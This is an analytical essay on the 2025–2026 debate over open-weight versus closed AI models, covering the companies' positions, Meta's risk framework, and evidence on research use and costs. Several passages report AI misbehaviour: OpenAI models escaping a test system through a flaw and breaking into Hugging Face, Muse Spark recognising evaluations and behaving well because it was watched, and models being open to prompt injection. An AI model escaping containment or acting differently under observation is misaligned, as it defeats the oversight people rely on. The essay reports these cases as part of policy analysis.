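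Sutskever gave a more careful version of the argument in an interview the next month, which Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023) transcribes. He granted that openness prevents power from concentrating among the people who build AI, and he thought it was great for models of low capability. But he argued that openness becomes irresponsible at some level of capability. His example was a model that could set up a biological research laboratory on request, doing the paperwork, renting the space and hiring the technicians.

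The interviewer then asked whether OpenAI had closed its models for this reason or for financial ones. Sutskever answered that capabilities were not yet high enough for safety to drive the decision, and that the field was in a "competitive phase". His unusually candid answer weakens the claim that OpenAI kept its models closed in that period mainly for safety.

In its March 2024 government submission, OpenAI wrote that it had worked with Microsoft to find and disrupt hackers working for several states, who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI could not have done this if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware. The case shows that monitoring can catch serious attackers. It is less clear how much the disruption set the hackers back, since OpenAI also wrote that even its most capable models were not yet "rated as especially risky". The company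 concluded that the United States needed both open-weight and hosted models.

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Goldman's *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025) presented the release as a way for the company to leave the "wrong side of history" while keeping its most valuable technology to itself. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) argued that the models would help smaller organisations and poorer countries, and that having capable open models made in the United States was good for the world.

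OpenAI had not dropped the security objection. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that attackers could retrain the models after release and that OpenAI would have no way to add protections or revoke access. OpenAI released them anyway because the larger model stayed below its threshold for high risk even after the company tried to make it dangerous by fine-tuning, and because other open models already did about as well on most of its biology tests. This reasoning is close to Sutskever's 2023 rule that a developer may publish a model until it becomes too capable. Sutskever had not explained how to measure capability before release, which OpenAI was now doing.

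### OpenAI on both sides in July 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3 put OpenAI in an awkward position. When journalists asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about a ban on Chinese models on 23 July 2026, he told them that "having more models is a good thing", as Forlini reported. Yet in the same week OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers in Washington about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was no argument against openness, but that it did show the need for a national framework that would let the government evaluate new models quickly and get the strongest tools to defenders. OpenAI did not explain how open weights would fit into that framework.

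Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, was much harsher. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* reports that he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" on X, meaning that they slow AI development. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes another of his posts, which warned that a world dominated by such models could end in "full AI communism". Both remarks seem to concern economics more than security. A company that spends billions training a model may struggle to earn the money back if customers can get a similar one free.

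OpenAI then signed the July letter defending open weights. Signing is consistent with its warnings, since the letter acknowledges that open weights carry risks and opposes only "premature restrictions". The signature is harder to reconcile with Ball's posts, although Ball may not have been speaking for the company. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that OpenAI "is also said to" be lobbying against open weights after signing, but names no source, so the claim deserves little weight.

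Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that in September OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules based on a model's capabilities, with independent assessment and an evaluation before deployment. The company had spent the summer opposing early restrictions on open models. Both positions can be sincere, but a developer of open-weight models would want to know how the rules would treat a model that nobody can withdraw once it is released.

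### Google's higher bar

Google has published the weights of its Gemma models since February 2024 while keeping Gemini, its most capable family, closed. In its launch post for Gemma, Google stated the security objection that a lack of restrictions can increase risks when a malicious person has the model, and that most AI safety tools are built for developers who control access and can filter requests. Google held Gemma to a higher standard than its closed models when testing for abuse because it had fewer ways to limit harm after release. The tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as well as cybersecurity.

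Google also made users of the early Gemma models agree to avoid harmful uses. It dropped those terms in April 2026, when it released Gemma 4 under the standard Apache 2.0 licence. VentureBeat reported that companies had chosen rival models because their lawyers had to review the old terms, which Google could change at will. Dropping the terms probably weakened security only slightly, since such terms do little to stop anonymous users.

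In 2024, Google promised a higher bar for open models than for closed ones when testing whether people could abuse them. Its 2026 announcement of Gemma 4 promised "the same rigorous infrastructure security protocols" as for its closed models. Those protocols protect the systems on which Google builds a model, so the change in wording doesn't show that Google relaxed its abuse tests. But the announcement no longer explains why an open model might need stricter tests.

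Google's objection is the mildest of the three. The company doesn't give security as its reason for keeping Gemini closed in either announcement, and it presents Gemini and Gemma as complementary products. The largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion weights and was designed to run on a single data-centre chip or, in compressed form, on a home computer. At its release it ranked third among open models in a popular comparison based on users' votes. Google has therefore published strong open models, but it hasn't had to decide publicly what to do about open weights at the frontier.

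On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test frontier models before release, according to Axios. The industry would fund it and the federal government would oversee it. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, and the reviews could later become binding.

### Where the three companies disagree

The closed labs agree that developers should test the most capable models before releasing them, but they are not the single bloc that the Axios headline about OpenAI and Anthropic uniting against open models suggests. Google and OpenAI signed the July letter but Anthropic did not, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, publicly supported the letter.

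The three companies also object for different reasons. Amodei thinks harmless open models benefit everyone and worries most about governments that may never publish anything. Ball, at OpenAI, finds the economic effects of widespread open models alarming. Google has mostly treated the problem as a matter of careful testing. Amodei's post is more positive than Ball's about the general value of open models, although OpenAI signed the letter and Anthropic did not.

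OpenAI and Anthropic have also backed different versions of a Massachusetts bill. The version Anthropic supported would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and would let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. Axios reported that OpenAI endorsed a weaker version without those requirements. Anthropic was therefore asking for stricter rules on closed models, including its own, while critics accused it of wanting to regulate only its open competitors.

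### What irreversibility does and doesn't prove

The companies' most solid point is that nobody can recall published weights. That alone doesn't show that publishing them does harm. Nobody can recall a published cookbook either. The argument needs further facts about the model, which a rough formula can separate. The expected extra harm from publishing a model, compared with keeping it closed, is about

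p × h × s × T

The expected extra harm from releasing the weights is p × h × s × T. Here p is the chance that the model has a dangerous ability that the developer's tests missed, and h is the harm per month if anyone can use that ability freely. s is the share of this harm that a closed developer would prevent through monitoring, repairs or withdrawal, and T is the number of months before attackers could get the same ability elsewhere. With invented values of 5% for p, $100 million for h, one half for s and six months for T, the expected extra harm is $15 million, which has to be weighed against any good the release does.

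Irreversibility matters because a closed developer can still act after discovering a mistake, which makes s larger. If p or h is close to zero, as it apparently was for GPT-2, permanence adds almost no harm. If someone else has already published an equally capable model, T is zero and so is the extra harm. OpenAI made this kind of argument when it compared gpt-oss with other open models.

One weakness of that comparison is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If several companies take turns publishing a model slightly more capable than the best open one, each can truthfully say that its release added little, while together they take open models past any threshold they would have refused to cross in one step. The formula is also a poor guide to catastrophes, because many small losses and a tiny chance of an engineered pandemic can have the same average.

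Developers of closed models may also stop less misuse than they would like. The state hackers whom OpenAI disrupted had been using its closed models before it stopped them, and The Decoder notes that AI labs can see continuing attempts at misuse in their own usage data. The number of attempts they miss is unknown. Being able to catch some misuse is an advantage of keeping a model closed, but customers and governments mostly have to trust the developer's account of how well it does so.

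The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is a harder case for the closed labs, because keeping the weights closed did not prevent it. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a commentary from the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that OpenAI had weakened the models' refusals for a test, and that the models got out through a flaw in the part of the test system that fetched software packages. OpenAI took about ten days to identify the problem, and by then Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion itself.

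A closed developer can act once it learns of a problem, so Mishcon de Reya goes too far in concluding that safeguards at the supplier mainly constrain honest customers. After the incident, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and tightened its controls, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. OpenAI could not have paused the same models if strangers had been running them from downloaded weights. The incident is strong evidence that closed models can be dangerous, but it does little to show that open ones would be no worse.

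A spy or a dishonest employee might also steal a closed model's weights, and the developer may not know. Mishcon de Reya therefore argues that restricting weights hinders low-level attackers but does little against a state that can steal a model or train its own. This seems right, so keeping weights closed offers limited protection against Amodei's primary concern. A secretly stolen copy is still a smaller problem than a public release if the main worry is that thousands of criminals will get the model.

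Keeping weights closed may only delay the spread of frontier abilities, as Mishcon de Reya also argues. OpenAI accepted much the same view in 2024, when it told the government that today's frontier abilities would eventually spread widely. It suggested using the delay to give operators of critical infrastructure early access to new models, and to improve the checks that companies make before they synthesise DNA for customers. A six-month delay is valuable only if defenders use it to prepare, for example if a water company repairs its systems before attackers get these abilities.

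### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics say the closed labs exaggerate these dangers to get rid of competition. They usually call this regulatory capture, which originally meant a regulator serving the industry it is supposed to control. In this debate it means a rich company asking for safety rules that its rivals can't afford to follow.

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that hurt start-ups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark called the attack perplexing and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei also rejected the charge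 and that Hoffman, an investor, defended Anthropic.

Kimi K3 renewed the dispute. Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, warned against controls influenced partly by "companies seeking regulatory capture", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He later wrote on X that the leading closed labs wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

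In August the investor Gavin Baker repeated a second-hand claim that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this nonsense. Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones, often by exempting developers with low revenue or low spending on training. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but thought open weights were only a partial remedy, because people still need computing power to train and run the models. He wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their particular risks. Sacks answered that a "DMV for AI", named after the American offices that license drivers, would make new models wait for approval while China moved ahead.

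Some of the evidence favours Amodei. He argued against a ban on Chinese models, even though it would have protected Anthropic from cheap competitors. The Decoder points out that his warnings about Anthropic's own models helped prompt the government action that took them off the market in June 2026, which hurt the company commercially. His critics have financial interests too. Martin Casado, who called Ball's remark about open weights stupid, is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and venture capitalists generally gain when the start-ups they fund can build on free models.

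On the other side, two of Amodei's three proposals would hold back Chinese developers who compete with Anthropic, and the US government says that one of those developers trained its model on Anthropic's. The exemptions also answer only part of the charge, because they protect only small laboratories that train their own modest models. Anthropic's serious open-weight rivals, such as Moonshot and Meta, are far too large to qualify, and thousands of small companies depend on the models those rivals publish.

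Kahn defends regulation by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison is a good one for the cost of compliance, which small restaurants survive even if large chains may find it easier. It is weaker for open weights, because their developers may face a rule they cannot obey however much they spend. If testing shows that a closed model can help with a serious attack, the company can add filters, monitor its users and ask for another test. The developer of an open-weight model has to build all the protection into the weights or not publish them. A safety test that treats open and closed models identically could therefore stop the most capable open releases even without a ban.

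That outcome would be justified if the danger is real and safeguards inside the weights are too weak. Otherwise, it would mostly protect the closed labs' income. Mishcon de Reya thinks exempting models below a capability threshold is the right structure, but says AI labs should not set the threshold alone.

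## What Meta has released and what it has held back

Zuckerberg and Amodei both accept that some models could be too dangerous to publish, so Meta's decisions help show where an advocate of openness sets that limit. Meta offered the weights of its main Llama models for download from 2023 to 2025. In the Muse family, which replaced Llama in April 2026, it has published two models and kept the most capable ones closed.

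| Date | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Open weights, Llama licence |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Open weights, Llama licence |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Open weights, Llama licence |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| June 2026 | Muse Spark Contemplating | Closed |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed, with paid access for developers |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
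| 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open (version 1.2) | Open weights, Muse Model License |

### From Llama to a closed model

Meta was in commercial trouble before it changed its policy. *Life After Llama* recounts critics' allegations that Llama 4's training data contained the answers to benchmark questions. In *Meta Superintelligence*, Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) traced Meta's alarm to when DeepSeek overtook it in open-weight models. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer.

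At the end of July 2025 Zuckerberg published a letter on superintelligence that said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" but set no limit on what it would publish. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took the quoted wording as a sign that Meta might be preparing to publish less. In the letter's next sentence, which The Decoder also quotes, Zuckerberg wrote that a free society requires empowering people as much as possible.

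Before the first Muse model came out, MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models* reported that Meta would start with closed models "to manage safety risks and protect specifications" and also meant to release open versions. The quoted phrase gives both a safety motive and a commercial one. Meta had apparently planned something like October's open release from the start, so the release was less of a reversal than it looked.

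### How Meta rates a model's risk

Meta published new rules for release decisions, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on 7 April 2026, the day before it launched Muse Spark. The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, change, contain or shut down an AI system. For each area, Meta lists disasters it wants to prevent and how a model might help cause them. Meta leaves nuclear weapons off the main list because the materials are harder to get than the knowledge.

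Meta's staff usually test a version of the model without safeguards. They rate it "moderate or lower" if it could not contribute substantially to any of the listed disasters, and "high" if deploying it could. They rate it "critical" if even continuing to develop it could contribute substantially to one, or if deploying it would make possible a disaster that could not otherwise happen and Meta cannot reduce that risk. Meta may deploy a high-risk model after adding safeguards and showing that they reduce the risk to moderate.

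The cybersecurity tests show how this works in practice. Meta starts with simple hacking puzzles that have one target and few defences, and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves a puzzle with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

A model sets off the alarm by scoring 75% in any category of puzzle, which corresponds to a success rate per attempt (p) of only about 13%. Meta then treats the model as high-risk until it has run harder tests, such as having the model try to break into a simulated corporate network without triggering any alerts. This is a sensible design because a false alarm leads only to some extra testing.

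Meta's example of an acceptable safeguard in biology is much less strict. On BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help someone develop biological weapons, a model passes if it refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% when users try to trick it with known attacks. Meta calls the figures illustrative and says it may raise them for riskier models or deployments. Filters outside the model might catch some unsafe answers, but people who download the model don't have to run those filters.

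### How open weights change the assessment

Meta wrote in a post on the framework that its standards apply to both open and closed frontier models, but it tests the two differently. Before publishing weights, Meta fine-tunes the model on the dangerous subject to estimate how capable an attacker could make it. It also assumes that attackers can train away the model's refusals. Meta does the same for a hosted model if customers can fine-tune it. A model might therefore be rated moderate risk in Meta's own app but high risk as a download.

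For hosted models, Meta also counts safeguards such as monitoring for abuse, limiting the number of requests and checking users' identity, but it cannot count these for models that people download. On a strict reading, the framework allows Meta to publish a high-risk model only if the refusals trained into the weights hold up against an attacker who can train the model further. This requirement addresses essentially the same concern as Amodei's objection.

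Meta allows itself to consider what an attack would cost, including the computing power the attacker would need. This makes a very large model look safer than a small one of equal ability, but the argument is weaker because hardware is easy to rent.

A bigger ambiguity is what Meta compares a model with. Several of the listed cyber disasters count only if the model makes an attack much cheaper or faster than it would be without frontier AI. On that comparison, a rival's dangerous model would not make Meta's own more acceptable. But Meta defines an uplift study, an experiment on how much a model helps people with a task, as a comparison with people who already have "existing AI models". If a Chinese open-weight model already gave the same help, Meta's model would show no uplift in such a study, and Meta could publish a model that it would hold back under the first comparison.

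Zuckerberg's own plans would make closed models more like open ones. In the August essay he proposes a fully private mode for personal agents, in which even Meta could not see what users do. This would remove much of the monitoring that makes a closed model easier to police. He also wants labs to help the police find people who misuse AI, which Meta would find hard to do while offering a private mode.

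### What changed from the February 2025 framework

Meta's earlier rules, the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, were simpler and in some ways firmer.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test for high risk | Would the model "uniquely enable" a disaster? | Could it "substantially contribute" to one? |
| Critical risk | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| High risk | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
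| Moderate or lower risk | Release | Deploy |
| Models covered | Those more capable than the most advanced existing models | Those with high capability in a risk area, or trained with at least 10²⁶ operations |
| Risk areas | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control |

Under the new rules a model gets a high rating more easily, because it only has to be a material factor in a disaster. But a high rating no longer carries the instruction "Do not release". Whether someone prefers the 2026 version to the old one probably depends on whether they trust Meta to test its safeguards honestly.

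The new definition of which models the framework covers is a clear improvement. The 2025 definition included only models that exceeded the best in existence, so a company that had fallen behind could have published models for years without the framework applying. The new threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would not be enough by itself. According to Fortune (2026), Meta claimed that Muse Spark's methods reached the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. As training gets more efficient, more dangerous models will fall below any fixed limit, which makes the capability criterion more important.

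Meta also stopped treating publication as the normal outcome. In its first framework, Meta wrote of continuing to "safely develop and release" advanced models. In the 2026 version, it changed this to "develop, deploy, and use", where deployment can take several forms, including closed release.

### Who decides

Under the April 2026 framework, either the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk can approve a model. Wang, the chief AI officer, is also responsible for building the models. Meta's board of directors has only general oversight of whether products comply with regulation, and the company has no independent safety board.

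In August Zuckerberg promised Meta's independent directors a say over safety criteria and releases. It is unclear whether their power to review each model lets them block its release, and Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who resist him. By October Meta was using its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. When it released Muse Spark Open, Meta said the model had met the framework's thresholds for release but did not mention any decision by the directors.

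### Why Muse Spark stayed closed in April

When Meta launched Muse Spark, it concluded that the model lacked the autonomous abilities and dangerous tendencies needed for the cyber and loss-of-control disasters on its list. So if a safety threshold kept the weights closed, it was most likely the one for chemical and biological weapons.

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) fits this explanation. It covers a version that Meta released in its assistant, Meta AI, in June, and approves that release on the grounds that the "multi-layered mitigations" already used for Muse Spark were still adequate. One example it gives is the model's refusal of hazardous requests in chemistry and biology. Some of these mitigations were guardrails outside the model, which Meta could not have sent along with the weights, so the same model could have been acceptable in Meta AI but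 not as a download.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* gives further grounds for caution. The model was less willing to help with cyber misuse than any rival model Meta compared it with, but it was vulnerable to attackers who adapted their prompts and to instructions hidden in material it read as an agent. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that the model recognised tests more often than any other it had seen. The model often identified a scenario as a trap and reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence when a model knows it is being tested, which matters most when a release cannot be undone.

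None of this proves that safety was the deciding reason Meta kept Muse Spark to itself. Meta also had good commercial reasons to do so, whatever the safety tests found. It had spent heavily to catch up, and it had just built a model that led its rivals on a few tests. *Life After Llama*, citing Meta's figures, reports that Muse Spark scored 42.8% on a hard set of health questions, for example, against 40.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

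### The open releases of August and October

ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reported that Muse Glimmer came out on the same day as Zuckerberg's essay. Meta made Glimmer by distilling Muse Spark, so some of what the closed model had learned became public in a much smaller one. Other people could republish it almost at once. The Hugging Face user arpecious posted a derivative, *Optime-30B*, along with Meta's own description of the original. Glimmer's release gives little evidence of which models Meta would withhold, because a model with 30 billion weights was neither Meta's most dangerous nor its most valuable.

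When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 as a closed model on 2 September, Wang called it competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and ahead of every current Chinese model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of version 1.3 but still planned to publish those of version 1.2. Constantin adds that European law gives Meta little reason to open such a model. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its requirements, but not if regulators class them as a systemic risk.

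Muse Wonder followed on Monday 12 October, and Muse Spark Open three days later. Meta acknowledged that the open model was less capable than Wonder, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026). *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta wants to keep Wonder proprietary and that Wang cited security and performance.

In its announcement of Muse Spark Open, Meta wrote that the extra safety training had produced "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". It gave no safety scores there, but referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon". Under the April framework, a move from closed to open release is a reason to update a model's safety report promptly. "Soon" may well count as prompt, but it would have been better to publish the full report before the weights,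 because outsiders who found a serious mistake in it could then have tried to persuade Meta to hold them back.

The Muse Model License looks more like a commercial measure than a safety one, because it protects Meta's income but would not stop an attacker. Unlike Muse Glimmer's licence, it lets only some developers use the model for free, which implies that others have to pay or reach an agreement with Meta.

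### Safety threshold or commercial interest

Most of this record fits two explanations. Meta may accept the security objection above some level of danger, or it may publish whatever it can no longer sell at a good price. Either way, it would keep its best model closed and publish a weaker one, because the most capable model is usually the most dangerous and the most valuable.

Muse Spark 1.1 already performed better than the original across a range of benchmarks, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, and version 1.2 came later. If the April model was too capable to publish, a fixed limit on capability would have ruled out its successor too, so something else must have changed by October. Meta points to the additional safety training, which is a good answer only if that training survives fine-tuning by an attacker. Meta's tests may also have shown that the model was less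 dangerous than Meta feared in April.

Commercial interest is a simpler explanation for the timing. By October Meta had two stronger closed models, Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder, so it gave up much less by releasing version 1.2 than it would have in the summer. Zuckerberg wrote in August that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable" in AI. Meta published the weights of version 1.2 six weeks after it released version 1.3.

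The two motives can also coincide. In September, Zuckerberg said that competition and liability give AI companies enough reason to act on safety on their own, according to CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026). Kanchwala's *'Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities'* reports that he also said Meta had delayed the rollout of Muse for further checks, though he may have meant the Muse app and not the release of any weights. A company that expects victims to sue it has a financial reason to hold back a dangerous model. That reason is weaker for open weights, because when an unknown person misuses an altered copy, it is harder to trace the harm to Meta and prove Meta responsible.

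Commercial interest probably decides when Meta publishes a model, while its safety rules affect how much it tests and trains the model first. No public case yet clearly shows the rules stopping a release that Meta otherwise wanted to make, but Muse Spark 1.3 could become one. Wonder has now overtaken it, so if commercial interest decides the timing, Meta will publish the weights within months, and sooner if a Chinese company releases something better. If Meta instead keeps 1.3 closed after the model has lost most of its commercial value, and publishes test results that explain why, that would be good evidence that its safety threshold does constrain releases.

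## Whether open release speeds development and helps start-ups catch up

The claim that open release speeds up AI development covers three possible effects. Scientists may do research they otherwise couldn't, companies may build cheaper products on models they didn't train, and new developers may grow into rivals of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Evidence for one effect is not evidence for the others. For example, if a travel site cuts its AI costs by running a downloaded model, that is evidence of cheaper products but not of new rivals to OpenAI.

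### Research that needs the weights

Some research is impossible without the weights. Closed models allow only limited and noisy evaluation, according to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), although some suppliers report the probability a model gave to its answer. Open weights are enough to compare models properly and to answer many questions in interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its answers. For example, a researcher who suspects that a model's answer is fixed before it writes out its reasoning can look for that answer in the model's intermediate calculations. Closed labs can do this with their own models, but outsiders can't check the results.

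Studying how training data shaped a model usually requires the data as well as the weights, or copies of the model saved during training. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the recipe for its training data. Mozilla campaigns for openness, so it had no reason to make these releases look worse than they were.

Whether this research needs frontier models is less clear. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gets 25%. Much better open-weight models were available. One obstacle was hardware. A well-equipped laboratory could study a model with 70 billion weights, but anything larger was far more difficult. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights.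 For most of these researchers, a good small model such as Muse Glimmer is probably more useful than a huge one. The exception is research on behaviour that appears only in very capable models, such as recognising a safety test.

### What scientists use

Scientists widely use open-weight models. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, collected more than half a million papers that cite one of 1,629 AI models, and classified each citation by whether the scientists had only mentioned the model, used it or customised it. Since 2019, 78% of the models scientists adopted were open.

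That figure doesn't show a strong preference for openness, because about 85% of the models that outsiders could definitely use were open. In the same collection, 48% of all models were open-weight and 8.6% were available with restricted access, while developers had kept most of the rest to themselves or left their status unclear. Scientists therefore picked open models slightly less often than chance would suggest. The figures on customisation are more informative. Scientists customised the model in 40% of adoptions of open models and 18% of adoptions of closed ones, though some presumably chose an open model because they already planned to customise it.

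Most of this work was also far from the frontier. Vision models, which analyse images, made up 62% of use, and nearly three-quarters of the models adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion weights. Use of closed models grew by 423% a year between 2020 and 2023, though from a small base, while use of open models grew by 24% a year.

More recent figures cover language models only. Dunivin (*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, 2026) searched 21 million articles and trained classifiers to separate papers that used a model from papers that only mentioned one. Among papers that relied on a single family of models, the share using OpenAI's GPT fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026, while open-weight families together reached 44.0%. Alibaba's Qwen alone accounted for 22.0%. Meta's Llama peaked at 12.0% in 2025 and fell to 8.6%.

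Dunivin warns against reading this as a general turn towards open science. Researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open-weight model, after allowing for field and date, and they mostly chose Chinese models. Few papers used very large models. Moonshot's Kimi family was the sole choice in 19 of 16,125 papers in 2026, although the data end before Kimi K3 came out.

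Neither Dunivin nor Trišović and colleagues compared research before and after a release, or laboratories with and without access. A chemist who used Qwen might have got the same result from GPT at a slightly higher cost. Their figures show that open weights are useful to many scientists, but not how much they sped up research, except in work like interpretability that could not have been done without them.

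### Cheaper products

The best evidence on prices comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to dozens of companies that run AI models. Nagle and Yue (2025) collected its prices and usage from May to September 2025 in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. The average price in the summer, weighted by use, was $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the open models scored about 90% as high as the closed ones.

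Nagle and Yue attribute the low prices mainly to competition between hosting companies. DeepSeek-V3 was available from 16 of them, which had to undercut one another, whereas only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was sold through five channels, all at the same price. This benefit depends on published weights, because a company can't host a model whose weights it doesn't have.

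Even so, open models received only about 21% of the tokens on OpenRouter and 4% of the revenue. Nagle and Yue estimated what customers could have saved by moving all their usage of each closed model to an open one that was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. In the middle estimate, spending would have fallen by about 71%. Applied to a world market of $35.1 billion, that comes to $24.8 billion in savings that customers passed up in 2025. They also estimated that if open models had vanished, their users would have paid only $0.35 billion to $1.23 billion more, partly because many could have moved to cheap closed models such as Google's Flash Lite series.

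The $24.8 billion figure is much less certain than the prices. OpenRouter handles around 1% of the market or less, and the calculation assumes that a model with a better score and a lower price is better overall. If many paying customers turn down such a model, the benchmarks are probably missing something they care about, such as reliability or the trouble of switching. Nagle and Yue accept this, and describe the sum as the value customers place on factors their study could not measure.

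The smaller figure is probably too low. Without open competitors, closed developers could have raised their prices, and the calculation leaves out everyone who runs a model on their own machines or fine-tunes it. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software. Meta commissioned the research described in the Linux Foundation's *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (2025), so funding is a bigger concern there.

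Open models' share of usage on OpenRouter has since grown a lot. Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, put it at 69.1% of tokens by July 2026, and Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten most used in August, seven of them Chinese. But a company that uses only Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic and never appear in OpenRouter's figures. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, chose not to rely on OpenRouter because it covers a narrow selection of users and models and its figures over-represent models that customers can't easily buy elsewhere.

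Longpre and colleagues studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day. To compare popularity, they included only downloads within a year of a model's creation, because automated software keeps fetching old models that nobody uses. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads, American developers for 15.8%, and individuals with no known affiliation for 33.8%.

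They also found a growing trade in compressing, fine-tuning and repackaging other developers' models. This trade could hardly exist without published weights, so it is good evidence that openness speeds up the work around a model. Downloads are a crude measure of use, because a company with a million customers may download a model once, while a hobbyist may download fifty and run none of them. Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face, which gave them unusually good data and a stake in the subject.

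*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that an investigation by two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as users of Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid the developers, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely businesses use such models.

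The committees object to these models on security grounds but don't dispute their commercial appeal. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes adoption to cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and concludes that no American open-weight model yet competes on price and performance. However, Airbnb and DoorDash are large, established companies, so only Anysphere of the three resembles the start-ups in Zuckerberg's argument.

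A free model can still be expensive for a small company to use. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Asked about their difficulties, 27% named the cost of computing and infrastructure, 24% named upkeep, and only 17% said the models weren't good enough.

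### When it pays to run your own copy

A company that runs its own copy of a model pays a fixed amount F each month for servers and staff, plus a running cost c for every million tokens. A paid service charges a price p per million tokens and nothing else. If the company uses T million tokens a month, its own copy costs F + cT and the service costs pT. The two are equal when

T = F / (p − c)

Suppose a company runs MiMo-V2.5, an open-weight model from Xiaomi, on a rented server. The server and part of an engineer's time cost $20,000 a month, and each million tokens adds $0.05. Both figures are invented. The prices in the table are real, but they cover only input tokens, which make up most of the traffic. The hosted price of MiMo-V2.5 comes from Inferse's *Open-Weight Models in 2026*, which copies OpenRouter's catalogue.

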